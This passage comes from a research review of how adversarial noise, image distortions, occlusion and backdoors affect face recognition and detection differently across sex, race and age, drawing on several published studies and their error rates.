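A pair of images can start closer to the threshold and still need more noise to reach it. A pair that is 0.30 away needs one level of noise if each level moves the score by 0.30, while a pair that is 0.15 away needs one and a half levels if each level moves the score by 0.10. A full test would therefore measure, for each group, both the distance from the threshold and how far each level of noise moves the score.

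### Impersonating someone of another skin colour, sex or age

In *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020) attacked VGG-Face, a network that assigns each photo to one of 2,622 celebrities. They used a collection with about 1,000 photos of each celebrity. With full knowledge of the network, they added noise to an attacker's photo in small steps until the network classified it as the chosen target. They measured the noise as the root-mean-square change per colour value and judged from sample pictures that noise above 2 levels out of 255 was easy to see.

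To compare groups, the researchers labelled celebrities by hand and kept only those whose labels they all agreed on. This left 100 young white men, 100 young white women, 100 old white men and 69 young Black men. The attackers were always young white men. With noise of up to 2 levels, they could impersonate about 40% of the women and of the older men, but 31.9% of the Black men. They had the most success against other young white men, and could impersonate 25.7% of them with noise of up to only 1.5 levels.

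The noise limit affected the results more than group membership did. Among randomly chosen celebrities, 10.4% of impersonation attempts succeeded with a limit of 1.5 levels and 39.9% with a limit of 2 levels. The conclusion that impersonation is usually hard therefore depends on the limit, which the researchers set by looking at a few pictures.

Li and colleagues infer that the network relies more on colour than on shape or texture, but they did not test this, for example by removing colour from the photos. The result also fits the distance explanation, since strangers from the same group usually score as more alike and so start nearer the boundary. A shortage of Black faces in the training data could also have contributed.

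Because every attacker was white, the lower success rate against Black targets does not show that Black people are harder to impersonate. NIST found more false matches among Black people than among white people in mugshots, so Black attackers might impersonate Black targets more easily than white attackers impersonate white targets. Testing this would require Black and white attackers who each try to impersonate targets from both groups.

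The effective sample is also smaller than the 6,900 pairs formed by the 100 attackers and 69 Black targets, because the same faces recur. In the worst case, where each target is either easy for every attacker or hard for every attacker, the gap of 8 percentage points has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A test with an 80% chance of detecting such a gap could need about 550 targets per group. Individual pairs did vary a lot. One pale-skinned man needed 1.8 levels of noise to pass for a target, while another needed 6.0 to pass for the same target.

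*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) does include attempts within each group. The researchers altered photos of ten public figures so that AI models would mistake one for another. The success rate was 62% among white celebrities and also among South Asian ones, but at most 29% for any pairing that involved Black celebrities, including with each other. This contradicts the prediction from NIST's false match rates. But three Black celebrities form only six pairings of attacker and target, and two South Asian ones only two, and the researchers warn that the groups are too small for conclusions.

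### One pattern for several photos, or for another network

Li and colleagues also looked for universal perturbations, single noise patterns that work on several photos of the same attacker. With noise limited to 2 levels, the success rate fell from 39.9% for one photo to 2.3% for two and 0.6% for three. In one example, the noise needed rose from 1.8 levels to 3.6 and then 7.9. An attacker walking past a camera would face this harder task because pose and lighting change from frame to frame.

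The noise also transferred poorly. The researchers gave 10,000 altered photos to a second network, AlexNet, which they had trained on the same celebrities. It misidentified most of them, but never as the intended target. The researchers suggest checking each face with two networks. That would stop the smallest perturbations, such as those in this test, which were barely enough to fool the first network. Larger ones can transfer, as they did to Microsoft's service in RobFR. Noise filters are a weaker defence, since all 100 altered photos that Li and colleagues filtered still fooled VGG-Face.

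Neither test's results were broken down by group, so it is unknown whether the difference between Black and white targets would persist under more realistic conditions.

### Who can hide

If the distance explanation holds for dodging, the people whom software recognises best should find it hardest to hide. *FairDeFace* (2025) tested tools that alter a face so that software no longer recognises the person. Black people, and Black men in particular, had high verification rates and, with most of the tools, the lowest success at hiding. ArcFace recognised women less well than men on two photo collections, and all but one of the tools hid women better than men.

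Asian men do not fit the pattern, because they were both harder to recognise than others and harder to hide. Their scores may respond less to the alterations, which distance alone would not capture. Some of the tools also replace the face instead of adding fine noise, so the starting score may matter less with those tools.

### Blur, noise and covered features

Ordinary distortions are easier to study than adversarial ones because they don't require a search for the worst change. Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2021), in *Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction*, altered one photo in each pair of MORPH mugshots and tested four networks at an FMR of 1%. The table shows ArcFace's FNMR, based on 3,000 genuine pairs for each sex.

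| Change to one photo | Men | Women | Women, if their scores had shifted as much as men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.3% | |
| Strong random noise | 5.9% | 9.3% | 12% |
| 3% of pixels turned black or white | 28.3% | 44.1% | 42% |
| Strong blur | 18.9% | 36.5% | 31% |
| Eyes covered | 3.9% | 13.9% | 8% |
| Nose covered | 7.6% | 25.0% | 14% |
| Area of a face mask covered | 8.0% | 31.0% | 15% |

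The last column is an estimate that assumes the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Before blurring, men's FNMR of 0.1% puts their average genuine score 3.09 standard deviations above the threshold. Blur raised their FNMR to 18.9%, which puts the average 0.88 standard deviations above the threshold, a drop of 2.21. Women's average started 2.71 standard deviations above the threshold, so the same drop would leave it at 0.50 and give an FNMR of 31%.

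For noise and blur, an equal shift explains most or all of the gap. The network was already less reliable for women, but on clean photos it rejected only ten pairs of women and three of men. Covering part of the face, however, caused well over one and a half times as many rejections of women as an equal shift predicts. These estimates are rough because they are based on so few errors, but even if men's true FNMR on clean photos were 1 in 3,000, the predicted FNMR for women with masks would be only 24%. NIST's 2020 mask reports had no results by group, so this is useful evidence that masks may widen the gap between women and men.

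*Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* found that covering part of the picture also lowered similarity scores more for women than for men. Averaged over nine networks and 1,000 celebrities, blacking out the 0.1% of pixels that mattered most to one of the networks lowered scores by 0.031 for women and 0.024 for men. Blacking out the top 1% lowered them by 0.125 for women and 0.104 for men, which widened the gap between their averages from 0.017 to 0.038. Covering a random 1% also lowered women's scores more, by 0.033 compared with 0.023 for men, so the difference did not depend on targeting the most important pixels. The study reports similarity scores, not error rates, so it doesn't show how many more women a system would reject.

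Results by race depend heavily on the kind of disturbance. When Majumdar and colleagues doubled the brightness of a photo, ArcFace rejected 56% of genuine pairs of white people and 15% of those of Black people. When they covered the nose, it rejected 10% of the white pairs and 19% of the Black pairs. Brightening pushes many pixels of a pale face to the maximum value, which erases detail, so the same setting damages some photos more than others. In the celebrity study, black patches reduced similarity most for East Asian and white people, perhaps because black pixels contrast more with light skin. A fair comparison would have to match the damage to the image as well as the setting.

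### Finding the face in a disturbed picture

Disturbances can also interfere with face detection, the step before recognition. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested three academic face detectors and three from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at five strengths to 66,662 photos, which produced about 5 million images.

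In 19 of 24 combinations of detector and photo collection, corruption affected people who looked masculine more than those who looked feminine, the reverse of the results for recognition. In four, it affected people who looked feminine more. The detectors always did worse on older people than on middle-aged ones. In the one collection with skin-type labels, all six detectors were less stable for people with darker skin, although this gap disappeared in dim light. The commercial detectors did not have consistently smaller gaps than the academic ones.

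These results are limited evidence about recognition, because Dooley and colleagues compared the box that a detector drew around a face in the corrupted photo with the box it drew in the clean one. A detector that drew the same wrong box both times would get a perfect score, and one whose box moved slightly would lose points even if recognition still worked. They suggest that hair may explain the result for sex, because it makes women's heads take up more of the picture, but they lacked the data to check.

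### Software that judges age and other traits

Some group comparisons come from software that predicts a trait instead of identity. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks to estimate age group, Black people's faces tended to lie closer to the decision boundary and Asian people's farther away. They approximated these distances using adversarial attacks and randomized smoothing. When they tested both methods on a simple model with known exact distances, attacks correctly showed which group was closer to the boundary in 125 of 151 comparisons, and randomized smoothing did so in 101. In *Two-Face*, Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021) audited commercial systems and report that accuracy gaps disadvantaging minority groups grew much larger with adversarial images.

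In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026), adding beard stubble changed the result of an age check for 24% of Indian faces, the highest share of any group. Eye makeup changed it for 4.8% of women and 2.4% of men. How close a person's estimated age is to the limit may also matter, since a small change is more likely to alter the result for someone near it. Groups with different age distributions could therefore have different rates of changed results even if the makeup or stubble affected every face equally.

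*FIDA* (2026) examines backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with a network so that a chosen feature triggers an error. The backdoors' success varied across five racial groups. The triggers included glasses and facial hair, which are more common in some groups than others, so a backdoor could also cause errors for people uninvolved in the attack. The researchers have not yet measured how often that would happen.

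### Whether training can close the gap

Making groups' error rates equal on clean data can make them unequal under attack. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a simple case in which the two groups are also the two classes that a model must tell apart. Suppose one group's values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other's have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. A boundary at 1.66 gives the fewest errors overall, with error rates of 4.8% for the first group and 12.1% for the second. Moving it to 1.33 makes both rates 9.1%. If an attacker can then move every value by 0.5, the rates become 20% and 14%, because more of the tightly clustered first group lies near the boundary. The average error rate under attack is 17%, compared with 15% for the boundary at 1.66.

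Face verification differs from this case because each demographic group has both genuine and impostor pairs. The proof is therefore a reason to test a fairness method under attack, but it isn't evidence that equal error rates always make face recognition easier to fool.

Adversarial training might narrow the gaps between groups or widen them. Tran and colleagues cite a study in which it widened differences in accuracy between classes, but the classes were not demographic groups. In RobFR, it also increased errors on clean photos. If it did so by lowering everyone's genuine scores equally, the group with scores nearest the threshold would have the largest rise in errors, as women did with blur. Nanda and colleagues instead added a term to the training loss that penalised unequal distances, which reduced the gap in their classification experiments. To settle the question for face recognition,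 researchers would need to train the same network with and without the defence, fix the overall FMR, and compare each group's errors on clean and attacked photos.
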